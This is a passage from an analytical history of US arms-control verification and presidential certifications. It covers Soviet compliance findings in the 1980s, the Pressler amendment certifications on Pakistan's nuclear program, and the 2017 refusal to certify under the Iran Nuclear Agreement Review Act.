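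One piece of evidence did support the accusation. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the two leaders signed the treaty, which suggested that Moscow had first kept to the limit and then exceeded it. But the Soviets may have moved their larger tests there from their Arctic site, and the pattern of testing had been similar in the two years before the treaty.

#### The split among the agencies and the joint experiment

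Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that the agencies split three to three that year on whether the Soviets had probably broken the limit. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense believed that they had. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie by keeping the charge. Under the present concurrence rule, the head of the CIA, who then also led all the intelligence agencies, could have blocked the finding.

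The public wording did not reveal the split. In the 1987 report, officials acknowledged that they were reviewing their methods but wrote that the finding "stands" for the time being. Hafemeister believes the process was politicized to relieve pressure on the United States to accept the complete test ban that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing. Van der Vink and Paine likewise argue that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site, and all three men clearly disliked the administration's policy. But the seismology supports their technical complaint, whether or not they are right about the motive.

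The two governments then agreed to measure one of each other's tests on site in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which its working length shrinks indicates the yield. But an error of one meter in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

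The Soviet half of the experiment took place on September 14, 1988. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from distant seismic records, using curves that predated the explosion. Applying the Nevada formula without correction to the P waves from an explosion of that size would have given about 330 kilotons.

A single test of known size let American experts check their correction for the site. The same correction applied to recordings of earlier tests, so the check gave indirect evidence about their size. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) states that on-site measurements and better geological data and methods had lowered the estimated size of both current and past Soviet tests. The committee ruled out any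 major violation. It thought the record was consistent either with full compliance or with "a few slight violations", for which it could see no clear military reason. The George H. W. Bush administration dropped the charge in 1990.

### Stated certainty and outcome

| Finding | Certainty in January 1984 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty | "Almost certainly"; an outright violation from February 1985 | Confirmed by Soviet admission in 1989 |
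| The Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons program | Violation | Confirmed by defectors and by Russian acknowledgment in 1992 |
| The Soviet Union was involved in toxin attacks in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan | Violation | Bee droppings explain the yellow spots; other evidence of attacks remains in dispute |
| Some Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons | "Likely" violation | Dropped in 1990; major breach ruled out, slight ones still possible |

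Officials' stated certainty was a poor guide to how well a finding would hold up. In January 1984 they were more confident about yellow rain than about the radar, but the radar finding held up better. They were more careful about the nuclear tests, calling a violation only "likely", so readers could tell that the charge might be wrong.

The two weak findings had a similar flaw. In both cases officials had real physical evidence but did not know enough about what innocent evidence would look like. They had yellow spots from Laos but had not established what ordinary yellow spots in the region were made of, and they had seismic magnitudes from Kazakhstan but no recording of an explosion there whose yield they had measured themselves. Both accusations weakened after scientists observed bees in Thailand and measured the yield of an explosion at Semipalatinsk. For the radar, the treaty described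 what a lawful early-warning radar would look like, and anyone with a satellite could compare the Soviet radar with that description. The biological weapons finding is harder to explain this way because much of the evidence behind it was secret. It may have been sound because several independent sources supported the same conclusion, but the public record from 1984 is too thin to show that.

These four cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show that about half of American findings are wrong. They are famous cases, chosen because later evidence happened to become available, and the first report also contained findings on missiles, coded test signals and a military exercise. Even if the four were a random sample with two clear successes, the true success rate could plausibly be between 7 and 93 percent. The count also depends on how the findings are divided, since the administration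 presented biological weapons and yellow rain as one. A "likely" finding that turns out wrong is not necessarily a mistake, because some likely things do not happen, so it would take a long series of such findings to show whether officials used the word well.

An error rate would also have to include the violations the government missed. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, a type the Soviet Union had promised to eliminate under the INF Treaty. According to Hafemeister, the Soviets had supplied 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. The United States had not known about these missiles, so its earlier reports had not mentioned them.

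## The Pressler amendment: certifying that Pakistan did not "possess" a bomb

The Pressler amendment of 1985 required the United States to stop aid to Pakistan unless the President certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear bomb. The Reagan administration could tell Congress that the Soviet Union had "likely" broken a limit on nuclear tests, but the certification on Pakistan did not allow that kind of qualified answer. Presidents signed the certification five times between November 1985 and October 1989, while Pakistan moved closer to a weapon. In October 1990, President George H. W. Bush declined to sign.

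### The question Congress chose

Reagan signed the amendment into law on August 8, 1985. It barred aid and arms sales to Pakistan in any fiscal year unless the President certified in writing that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the proposed aid "will reduce significantly the risk" that it would possess one. The first condition is factual, while the second is closer to a policy condition because it requires a forecast of what the aid would achieve. Congress did not define "possess" in the amendment and gave the President no waiver.

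Congress had already made an exception for Pakistan. The Symington amendment of 1976 barred most aid to countries that traded in uranium enrichment technology outside international inspection. President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because it was secretly building an enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the channel for American support to the mujahideen, the Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army. In 1981 Congress let the President waive the Symington ban for Pakistan and soon authorized $3.2 billion in aid over six years.

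*The Making of Pressler Amendment*, an excerpt from Senator Larry Pressler's memoir, describes how the Senate Foreign Relations Committee settled on the wording. In March 1984 the committee took up a draft by the Democratic senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn. It would have required the President to certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear device, and that it was not acquiring goods to make one. In April the committee replaced this draft with one by Pressler and two other Republicans that covered only possession and the effect of aid.

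Pressler says that his party controlled the Senate and wanted a Republican name on the amendment. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, which presents declassified records, the White House and its supporters also wanted a weaker test than Glenn's. A President could not honestly have signed Cranston's version even in its first year, because a 1983 US government assessment, quoted in Pressler's *Pakistan and the F-16's* (1995), had found "unambiguous evidence" that Pakistan was pursuing a nuclear weapons program. He could sign Pressler's version until Pakistan had a device.

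The second condition gave the White House little trouble, although Pressler had expected it to be the strict one and thought no President would be able to certify it. It was a forecast about aid, which nobody could prove wrong at the time of signing, and Reagan and Bush sent Congress the same supporting paragraph with all five certifications.

### Red lines outside the statute

The administration also set its own limits for Pakistan, which officials called "red lines". In December 1982 Reagan told General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology, violate international safeguards, or extract plutonium from reactor fuel without inspection.

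This list left out uranium enrichment, although the enrichment plant at Kahuta was Pakistan's most likely source of bomb material. Power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while bombs generally use about 90 percent. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, describes how officials added a 5 percent limit in September 1984. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to tell Zia plainly that enrichment above 5 percent could end American aid. He warned that vaguer language might lead Zia to expect aid even if he began to stockpile weapons. Reagan wrote only that higher enrichment would have the "same implications" for the relationship as the other forbidden steps. In his reply, Zia promised not to embarrass the administration but did not mention the limit.

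The red line on enrichment was stricter than the statute, because Pakistan could cross it without possessing a device and the President could still certify. The first red line, on assembly, was looser, because a country with a bomb in pieces might arguably possess one without crossing this line. Congress had not written any of the red lines into the amendment, so Pakistan faced no automatic penalty when it crossed one.

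### The first two signatures

Reagan first certified on November 25, 1985. Officials had believed since 1981 that Pakistan could probably design a working device, and that it lacked only the nuclear material. Twelve days after he signed, the Defense Intelligence Agency relayed a source's claim that Pakistan had "produced an atomic weapon in early October" with Chinese help. The agency had received similar reports and was still trying to confirm this one. The report gave officials a specific reason to doubt the certification, although an unconfirmed report does not show that the certification was false.

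By June 1986 the shortage of material seemed to be ending. In the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency memo *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), Adelman told the White House that Pakistan was enriching uranium to levels high enough to produce "one or more nuclear devices" and that Zia "has lied to us again". He asked on what basis the administration could "convincingly" make the certification due that fall. He wanted Reagan to make Zia choose between enrichment and American aid.

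The State Department took a softer line. In a briefing book for the Pakistani prime minister's visit that July, its officials wrote that certification would be "very problematic" unless Pakistan quietly restrained its enrichment program. They also noted that Kahuta at full capacity could make enough material for several bombs a year. Yet they assessed that Pakistan "does not possess a device", and Reagan certified on October 27. A week later, the newspaper report *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* quoted an official who said that nobody should take the certification as American approval of the program, and that the administration still had "serious concerns" about the future.

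### The Pervez case and the winter of 1987

In July 1987 US Customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman, for trying to buy materials for Pakistan's nuclear program. He wanted maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in enrichment centrifuges, and beryllium, a metal used in bombs. He had also tried to bribe an official for an export license. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) collects the documents on what followed.

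The arrest made another 1985 amendment relevant. Sponsored by Representative Stephen Solarz, it cut off aid to any non-nuclear country that illegally exported, or tried to export, American goods that would contribute significantly to its ability to make a bomb. The ban took effect only if the President determined that the goods were meant for that purpose, and he could waive it. So if the President did nothing, aid continued, whereas under the Pressler amendment it would have stopped.

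State Department and Justice Department lawyers wanted to give the President as much discretion as possible over when to act. They had a respectable argument, since a determination before the trial might prejudice it. Solarz replied that Congress had intended the President to act as soon as he believed, on a preponderance of the evidence, that the illegal conduct had occurred. Adelman feared that State's lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the law.

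Michael Armacost, the third-ranking official at State, met Zia in August and told him that American information indicated enrichment above 90 percent at Kahuta. Zia laughed off the charge and said the United States would have to accept his word. By then the administration knew that Pakistan had gone far past the enrichment line.

American aid had meanwhile lapsed, because the Symington waiver expired on September 30 and Congress had not renewed it. In November, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan* reported administration sources as saying that the President would soon make the certification, opening the way for a $4 billion aid package. One official told the newspaper that there was "no way we can confirm" that Pakistan had nuclear weapons. But Congress had required the President to state that Pakistan did not have a device, so being unable to confirm that it did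 was not enough by itself.

Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan to certify at once. Adelman disagreed in *Certification on Pakistan* (1987), a memo to the President dated November 21. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he did not claim that Pakistan possessed a device, but asked Reagan to delay the certification to keep pressure on Pakistan, and to invoke the Solarz amendment. But if Reagan believed that Pakistan had no device, withholding the certification as a bargaining tool would also have used a statement of fact to serve policy, though in the opposite direction.

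On December 17, 1987, a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts. The same day, in *Letter, President Reagan to Speaker of the House, Enclosing Presidential Determination* (1987), Reagan told Congress he had "concluded that Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device". Five days later Congress renewed the Symington waiver until April 1990, about two and a half years instead of the six Reagan had requested.

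Morton Abramowitz, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote on December 29 that Pakistan's purchasing network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding". He linked the steel to the laboratory that ran Kahuta, and the beryllium to Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission. His memo undercut Zia's claim that Pervez had no connection with the government.

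On January 15, 1988, Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment and waived it. In doing so, he formally determined that Pakistan had meant to use the goods to make a nuclear explosive device, less than a month after certifying that it did not possess one. The two statements are consistent, since a country building a bomb may not have finished it. But the determination would have barred him from signing Cranston's version of the certification. Representative James Leach had said the previous July that the Solarz amendment put an administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable".

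Pervez later won the right to a new trial because of a Supreme Court decision on entrapment. He pleaded no contest to the beryllium charge and left prison in April 1990. The State Department's chief lawyer wrote that the outcome did not suggest innocence or a weak case.

### What "possess" could mean

By the late 1980s the dispute was more about what counted as "possessing" a bomb than about whether Pakistan was trying to build one. Pakistan argued that it did not possess a bomb because it had not assembled one. Pressler replied that by this logic Pakistan could have hundreds of weapons without "possessing" any, as long as it left the last screw loose on each. He also pointed out that the United States had stored its weapons as separate components in the 1950s and was obviously a nuclear power. According to Pressler, even the State Department conceded that a country could possess a bomb it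 had not assembled.

The legal advice behind the five signatures is not public, but the decisions themselves narrow down the possibilities.

| What "possess" might require | When Pakistan reportedly had it | Years in which a President could not have signed |
|---|---|---|
| A design and enough highly enriched uranium | By mid-1986 | 1986 onward |
| Finished metal cores and the other main parts | July 1990 | 1990 onward |
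| An assembled device | No firm public evidence before the 1998 tests | None before the tests |

Only the second meaning fits all six decisions. Reagan signed the certification in October 1986, after Adelman's warning about highly enriched uranium, so the administration evidently rejected the first. The third is unlikely because Bush refused to certify in 1990 although Pakistan had apparently not assembled a weapon. As late as 1995, Pressler referred to Pakistan's decision not to assemble one.

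A British document supports this reading. According to NonProArchive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), the American official Reginald Bartholomew met Pakistani officials in Islamabad after the cutoff to discuss how certification could resume. The Pakistanis said they had met two American conditions, on producing highly enriched uranium and converting it into metal. They could not meet the third, destroying their existing cores and other bomb components, because of domestic politics. So by that time, at least, the United States counted having the parts of a bomb as possession.

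This does not prove that officials applied the same test every year. They may have used a looser one in 1987, when the war made aid more valuable, without having to disclose it. Some of the intelligence also suggests that Pakistan had the parts earlier. According to a German memo published in 1990, a British official believed in 1987 that Pakistan already had "a few small" nuclear weapons. If he was right, Reagan's certification that December was false under any of the three meanings, whether or not Reagan knew it.

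### Richard Barlow

Richard Barlow worked on Pakistan at the CIA from 1985 to 1988, and his duties included supplying information for the certifications. The Director of the CIA gathered intelligence from all the agencies, but the recommendation to the President went through the Secretary of State. Barlow later said that officials had misled Congress and that he lost his job for objecting. His case led to four inspector general investigations, a criminal investigation and, at the Senate's request, an inquiry by the US Court of Federal Claims. The hearing officer, Judge Bruggink, upheld Barlow on one important point in his 2002 report, *Barlow v. United States*, but rejected his claim for compensation.

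The point the judge upheld concerns a secret briefing for a House subcommittee on July 22, 1987, shortly after the Pervez arrest. General David Einsel, the senior intelligence officer for nuclear proliferation, answered questions about Pakistan's activities. Barlow thought some of the answers were wrong and contradicted him during the briefing. At the trial the government did not try to defend Einsel's answers. Barlow's former supervisor Charles Burke, whom the judge found impressive, testified that he agreed with Barlow and believed the error was not accidental. The judge accepted that Einsel's testimony was "materially incorrect" and noted that the CIA had later corrected it in writing. He made no finding that Einsel had intended to deceive.

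The CIA soon took Barlow off Pakistan, which Barlow regarded as punishment. Burke said he and his colleague had concluded that working on Pakistan was a waste of Barlow's time, because their office's views were having no effect on policy. The judge believed Burke, whose explanation clears the two supervisors of punishing Barlow but also suggests that technical analysts had little influence on the certifications.

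In January 1989 Barlow moved to the Defense Department as a probationary employee. On July 12 the CIA briefed the same subcommittee on Pakistan again. Barlow was not there, but a State Department lawyer gave him the impression that the answers had been misleading. He told his superior, Gerald Brubaker, and said he wanted to talk to House staff about it. On August 4 Brubaker gave him notice of dismissal, and the department suspended his security clearance a few days later. Barlow resigned from the post, took temporary assignments, and left the department in 1992.

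Judge Bruggink found that the CIA's witness had answered truthfully that day. He had sounded evasive partly because of his manner and partly because of secrecy rules. Solarz, who chaired the subcommittee, also sat on the House Intelligence Committee and asked about matters too secret for the other members in the room, so the witness could neither answer nor hint at the answer. As a result, most of the members who oversaw aid to Pakistan knew less than their chairman, even when nobody lied to them.

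The judge also found that Barlow's account of what he had told Brubaker had changed. In 1993 Barlow said he had never accused anyone of lying, but at the trial he testified that he had reported a clear violation of law. Brubaker had thought about dismissing him as early as April and had complained about unfinished assignments and neglected reading. But in a memo written the day before the notice, Brubaker also cited Barlow's plan to speak to the House staff, and he left this out of the notice. The judge acknowledged that this and the timing made Barlow's claim plausible, but he still concluded that the proposed dismissal was not an injustice.

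He could not examine all the evidence. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, even the court could not see the transcript of the July 1989 briefing, and Brubaker had died before the trial.

These findings do not settle Barlow's other allegations. He suspected that State Department officials had warned a target of the Pervez investigation, who escaped arrest. Armacost told Zia in August 1987 that State had alerted Pakistan to an urgent problem with its purchasing, but also said that State had tried and failed to learn about the Customs investigation. Barlow also objected to Defense Department testimony in August 1989 about a planned sale of F-16 fighter jets to Pakistan. He believed the prepared text was false in stating that the aircraft could not deliver nuclear weapons without substantial technical data from the United States. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in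 2007 that Barlow's allegations about Pakistani export violations, and about official attempts to conceal them, were ultimately corroborated. The judge could still have been right about the dismissal, because he was deciding whether the government owed Barlow money.

### The refusal of 1990 and the stranded aircraft

Bush did not certify, so the ban took effect on October 1, 1990, the first day of the fiscal year. About $500 million in aid was at stake, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Nuclear Concerns Endanger Pakistan Aid*.

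Pakistan had ordered 28 F-16s that the United States could no longer deliver. American taxpayers had financed 11 of them, and Pakistan had paid about $650 million for the other 17. The Air Force stored the aircraft in Arizona, and the contract made Pakistan responsible for the storage costs. By Pressler's count, Pakistan used about $150 million in American military credits to buy the 11 American-financed aircraft after the ban had begun.

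Pressler said that Pakistan had bought the planes knowing the law and had not been candid about its program. He opposed delivery because an F-16 can carry a nuclear bomb. In 1995 he proposed giving the 11 to the Philippines and selling the 17 to Taiwan. President Clinton was open to a sale, but he worried that Pakistan would get back much less than it had paid.

Congress relaxed the law that year with the Brown amendment, which narrowed the ban to military aid and arms sales. According to the U.S. Code's *Assistance to Pakistan*, the amendment also made exceptions for purposes such as drug control, counterterrorism and peacekeeping, and let the United States deliver military equipment that Pakistan had ordered before October 1990. It excluded the F-16s by name. Congress reduced the penalty for failing the first condition but kept the condition itself, which Pakistan still could not meet.

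After Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, no President could truthfully have certified that it had none. Congress responded by authorizing waivers. Hathaway's *Confrontation and Retreat* lists a one-year waiver authority in 1998 that excluded military aid, and an indefinite one in 1999 that covered all the provisions of the Pressler amendment. The certification requirement and the F-16 restriction were still in the U.S. Code in September 2025.

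### New evidence or the end of the Soviet war

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and the United States cut off aid to Pakistan twenty months later. Many Pakistanis concluded that Washington had acknowledged the bomb only when it no longer needed Pakistan as an ally. The Wilson Center's account leans toward the same view, saying that until 1990, after the Soviets had left, Washington never let a public controversy develop that could force it to stop aid.

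The timing does not fit this explanation very well. Bush certified on October 5, 1989, almost eight months after the Soviet withdrawal, in a single sentence that repeated the two conditions (*Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, 1989). If the administration had been waiting for the Soviets to leave, it could have stopped certifying then. On March 28, 1990, Bush also waived the Symington ban for another year because aid to Pakistan was "in the national interest" (*Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, 1990).

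Senior officials later said that decisive evidence about Pakistan's program arrived only in July 1990. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said in a 1991 television interview that Pakistan had "machined 6 nuclear warheads" that same month. Shaping metal into cores would have been a new step beyond enrichment, and it matches the middle meaning of "possess".

The administration's conduct after the refusal also suggests that the evidence compelled it to refuse. It reportedly asked Congress to let aid continue for six months, to give a newly elected Pakistani government time to reverse the nuclear policy. In April 1991 Bush urged Congress to drop the certification requirement, promising that nonproliferation would remain a priority whether or not the law required it. The administration would have had little reason to make either request if it had wanted to end its relationship with Pakistan.

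Still, the withdrawal probably mattered. The October 1989 signature is only weak evidence against this, because the mujahideen were still fighting the government the Soviets had left behind, and Pakistan remained useful. American officials also knew in 1989 that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the red lines. An official at Adelman's agency had predicted in December 1987 that the United States could not sustain a close relationship after the war without real nuclear restraint from Pakistan. The evidence of July 1990 best explains why Bush refused to certify in October 1990. If the same evidence had arrived in 1987, Reagan might have read "possess" more narrowly, or asked Congress for a waiver, which it very likely would have granted.

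### Whether the certifications misled Congress

Congress had considered a stricter certification and rejected it. Any member who read the law could see that it covered only whether Pakistan possessed a bomb, not whether it was building one. Members also knew much of what the certification left out. Newspapers reported in 1986 that Pakistan had made weapons-grade uranium, and Solarz had confronted Zia about it that May. The Pervez trial was public. Congress renewed the Symington waiver within days of the verdict and extended it again in 1989 and in 1990, the last time after Bush had refused to certify. Pressler writes that "everyone knew" Pakistan was still acquiring bomb technology, although he also says he was astounded that Reagan never enforced the amendment.

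On the public evidence, the certifications seem to have been lawful under the first condition, which covered only whether Pakistan possessed a device. Even Adelman, the most persistent critic inside the government, is not known to have told Reagan that it did. He objected that aid without pressure would let Pakistan get one.

The certifications are harder to defend on the second condition, that aid would significantly reduce the risk of a Pakistani bomb. The program advanced every year that the President certified this. Pressler argued that Pakistan made its greatest nuclear progress when American aid was at its highest. Officials could answer that Pakistan might have moved even faster without the aid, and that it had not tested a weapon. Reagan claimed in January 1988 that Pakistan still honored "crucial nonproliferation criteria", presumably the remaining red lines. It was possible in 1985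 that aid was slowing Pakistan down, but by 1989 that claim needed more support, and the certification only repeated a paragraph from the previous four years.

Officials also went beyond the narrow question when they spoke to Congress. Einsel's incorrect briefing is the clearest case, because the government later declined to defend it. In February 1988 Robert Peck, a State Department official, told a House subcommittee that American support had influenced Pakistan's "decision to forego the acquisition of nuclear weapons". A month earlier Reagan had formally determined that Pakistan was trying to obtain materials to make a bomb. Peck's statement might be true if "acquisition" meant owning a finished weapon, but a listener would naturally have taken it to mean that Pakistan had stopped trying to get one.

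The certification sent to Congress did not include the dissent that would have helped members most. Adelman could write directly to Reagan, but nothing required Reagan to forward the memos to Congress. By contrast, a President must forward the laboratory directors' letters on American warheads. Historians obtained Adelman's memos through declassification requests decades later.

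## The 90-day Iran certifications: factual and policy conditions in one signature

In 2015 Congress required a certification on the JCPOA, the nuclear deal with Iran, that put factual and policy conditions under a single signature, as the Pressler amendment had. Two administrations signed the certification until October 2017, when President Trump refused. He based his refusal on a policy condition, but he accused Iran of violating the deal on the same day, which made it easy to confuse the accusation with the reason for the refusal.

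### What the law requires

The U.S. Congress' *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015), or INARA, became law on May 22, 2015, while negotiators were still negotiating with Iran. It sets out one set of steps for a new agreement and another for the years after the agreement takes effect.

Within five days of reaching a nuclear agreement with Iran, the President must send Congress the text, including any annexes and side agreements, and the Secretary of State's assessment of how well the United States could verify Iran's compliance. The Secretary must assume that Iran could use every method of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit. The President must also certify, among other things, that the agreement meets American nonproliferation objectives. Congress then has 30 days to review the agreement, during which the President may not lift statutory sanctions. Congress can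 block the sanctions relief by enacting a resolution of disapproval, but the President can veto it.

Negotiators concluded the JCPOA on July 14, 2015, and the Obama administration sent it to Congress with this first certification five days later. Congress had given itself 60 days instead of 30 to review an agreement that arrived that summer. Senate Democrats blocked a resolution of disapproval in September, and the deal went ahead.

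From then on, the President had to determine at least every 90 days whether he was "able to certify" four conditions.

| Condition | Kind | Public evidence in October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran is "transparently, verifiably, and fully" implementing the deal | Factual | Inspectors reported that Iran was meeting its commitments |
| Iran has committed no material breach, or has cured it | Factual, with some judgment about what is "material" | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told senators that he saw no material breach |
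| Iran has taken no action, even in secret, that could significantly advance a weapons program | Factual, but hard to verify | The administration had certified this in July and published nothing to the contrary |
| Sanctions relief is "appropriate and proportionate" to Iran's nuclear steps, and "vital" to US national security | Policy | The President and his defense secretary disagreed about the value of the deal |

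The factual conditions leave some room for interpretation. Congress defined a material breach as one that substantially benefits Iran's nuclear program, shortens the time Iran needs to get a weapon, or undermines the purposes of the agreement. Officials can disagree about whether a given lapse is that serious. The third condition for certification extends beyond the deal and, like the claim that Pakistan had no bomb, requires the president to certify that something is absent.

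The fourth condition differs because it requires a judgment about whether sanctions relief is proportionate to the steps Iran took. Iran could therefore fail it while keeping every promise it had made. By early 2016 Iran had shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium and poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, according to Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026). No inspection could establish how much sanctions relief those steps were worth. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the U.S. Compliance Certification*, published before the refusal, called proportionality "a subjective judgment that has no basis in the JCPOA".

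If the President does not certify, sanctions do not return automatically, but party leaders in either chamber have 60 days to introduce a bill restoring them. The vote may come later. Congress fixed the bill's wording in advance, leaving a blank for the sponsor to list the laws to be revived. Committees cannot keep the bill from reaching the floor, where the House debates it for two hours and the Senate for ten, and senators cannot filibuster it. The President can veto the bill, although one who has just refused to certify would probably sign it.

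Congress wrote a separate procedure for possible breaches. Within ten days of receiving "credible and accurate" information about a potentially significant breach, the President must pass it to Congress. He then has 30 days to determine whether the breach is material and whether Iran has cured it. If it is material and Iran has not cured it, Congress can use the same expedited procedure to hold a vote.

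The 90-day certification has few of the safeguards that Congress built into the compliance report. The Director of National Intelligence does not have to concur in it, and the President does not have to explain his reasons for certifying. The Arms Control Association found it unclear whether he would have to submit any evidence if he declined to certify.

### The signatures and the evidence behind them

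The Obama administration certified each time until it left office, although Iran twice exceeded the deal's limit on heavy water, which is used in reactors well suited to making plutonium. Iran had agreed to hold no more than 130 metric tons for the time being, and the IAEA found it slightly above that limit in February and November 2016. Both times Iran exported the excess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017). The administration evidently read "fully implementing" to allow a small lapse that Iran quickly corrected. That reading was sensible, but Trump later cited the lapses.

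Secretary of State Rex Tillerson signed the Trump administration's first certification on April 18, 2017. In the same letter, he told Congress that the President had ordered a review of whether sanctions relief was vital to national security. The administration thus certified the policy condition before deciding whether it agreed with it.

Tillerson certified again on July 17. His certification covered the condition that Iran had taken no covert action that could significantly advance a weapons program. The next day General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that on the evidence given to the intelligence community "it appears that Iran is in compliance". On July 25, however, when the next 90-day period had barely begun, Trump prejudged a question of fact by telling The Wall Street Journal that he would be "surprised" if Iran were found compliant at the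 end of it.

The evidence did not support his prediction. According to the Congressional Research Service, every IAEA report after January 2016, including the one of August 31, 2017, documented that Iran was carrying out its obligations. In September Tillerson told reporters at the United Nations that the inspectors had confirmed Iran's "technical compliance". In early October Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told senators that staying in the deal was in the national interest.

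The inspectors' reports covered some conditions better than others. The IAEA could measure heavy water and count centrifuges at declared sites, which bears directly on the first condition. Its evidence on secret weapons work was thinner. The agency could ask to visit a military site if it had grounds for concern, but it had not reported whether it had asked since the deal took effect. A President therefore needed his own intelligence agencies for the third condition, and Selva's testimony suggests that they had found nothing to contradict the inspectors.

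### The refusal of October 13, 2017

On October 13, two days before the next certification was due, Trump announced in a speech that he would not make it. Tillerson explained in a letter to Congress that day that he was "unable to certify" that continued sanctions relief was appropriate and proportionate to what Iran had done to end its illicit nuclear program. The Congressional Research Service quotes nothing from the letter that suggests the administration relied on any of the three factual conditions.

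Trump went much further in the speech, saying that Iran was "not living up to the spirit of the deal" and accusing it of multiple violations, citing the two heavy water overruns. The IAEA had recorded both, but Iran had corrected them before Trump took office, and his administration had since certified twice that Iran was fully implementing the deal. The Congressional Research Service noted that his claims of nuclear violations contradicted statements by the IAEA, the other parties and the US government.

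Yukiya Amano, who headed the IAEA, responded the same day by saying that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Britain, France and Germany, which had negotiated the deal with the United States, said that preserving it was in their "shared national security interest".

Congress did not restore the sanctions, and Trump had not asked it to. In his letter, Tillerson proposed that Congress amend INARA to address what the administration saw as the deal's flaws. Two Republican senators, Bob Corker and Tom Cotton, outlined an amendment under which sanctions would return automatically if Iran came within a year of being able to build a bomb. The amendment never became law, and the 60 days ran out in mid-December without a fast-track bill.

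Meanwhile, the United States continued to comply with the deal. An American ambassador told a UN meeting on October 23 that his country would keep meeting its commitments, and in January 2018 Trump renewed the sanctions waivers for what he said was the last time. On May 8 he withdrew from the deal. He didn't need a finding of breach or a vote in Congress, because he could stop renewing the waivers on his own authority.

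### Lawful or misleading

Trump's defenders can point out that Congress required all four conditions for a signature and chose to make one of them depend on the President's opinion of the deal. Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that the deal was "an embarrassment to the United States". He could hardly have signed a statement that the relief it gave Iran was vital to American security. In this respect, the signatures of April and July need more explanation than the refusal in October. Neither the terms of the deal nor Iran's conduct had changed much in the three months before the refusal, but the administration had finished its review.

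Trump's reasons only partly fitted the condition Tillerson invoked, which requires sanctions relief to be proportionate to Iran's nuclear measures. His complaint that the limits on Iran's program would expire is relevant to that condition, but his complaints about Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups are not. Those complaints would have fitted the "vital" test better, but the letter did not rely on it.

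In a speech on September 5, Nikki Haley, the U.S. ambassador to the United Nations, had also said that the President might refuse to certify because he believed that Iran had violated the deal, that the sanctions relief was disproportionate, or that the relief did not serve national security. Anyone who remembered the speech and read Tillerson's letter would have known that the refusal was not a finding that Iran had cheated.

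Few people read such letters, however, and the usual shorthand for the refusal was misleading. Reuters reported that Trump had chosen not to certify that Tehran was complying with the deal. Even the Congressional Research Service, which explained the ground for the refusal correctly, wrote of "the decision not to certify Iranian compliance". Both descriptions are literally true, because Trump certified nothing, but a reader unaware of the fourth condition would naturally conclude that Iran had failed an inspection. Congress is partly to blame, because it gave the paragraph containing all four conditions the heading "Compliance certification".

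The refusal was lawful, and Tillerson's letter described it honestly. Trump's speech was misleading because it cited old lapses, since corrected, when announcing a decision that did not depend on them. If Congress had required a separate answer on each condition, the administration would probably have had to answer yes to the first three, which would have made it harder to accuse Iran of violating the deal.

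If officials had had credible evidence of significant cheating, INARA would have required them to send it to Congress within ten days and to rule on it within another 30. Trump instead refused to certify on policy grounds, which required no such evidence. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a report of a material breach would almost certainly have led the other parties to ask whether the IAEA had found the same thing. Refusing on policy grounds avoided that question and opened the same fast track in Congress.

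Later evidence mostly supports the inspectors. The US intelligence agencies still judged in January 2019 that Iran was complying with the deal, and Iran did not begin openly exceeding the deal's limits until that summer. The seized archive of Iran's past weapons work is a fair argument against having trusted Iran in 2015, but it does not show that Iran was building a weapon in 2017.

### Whether INARA covers a new agreement

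INARA has no expiry date and did not lapse when the United States left the JCPOA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026). It applies to any agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran" that commits the United States to act, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. Congress defined "agreement" this broadly so that a President could not avoid review by choosing an informal format.

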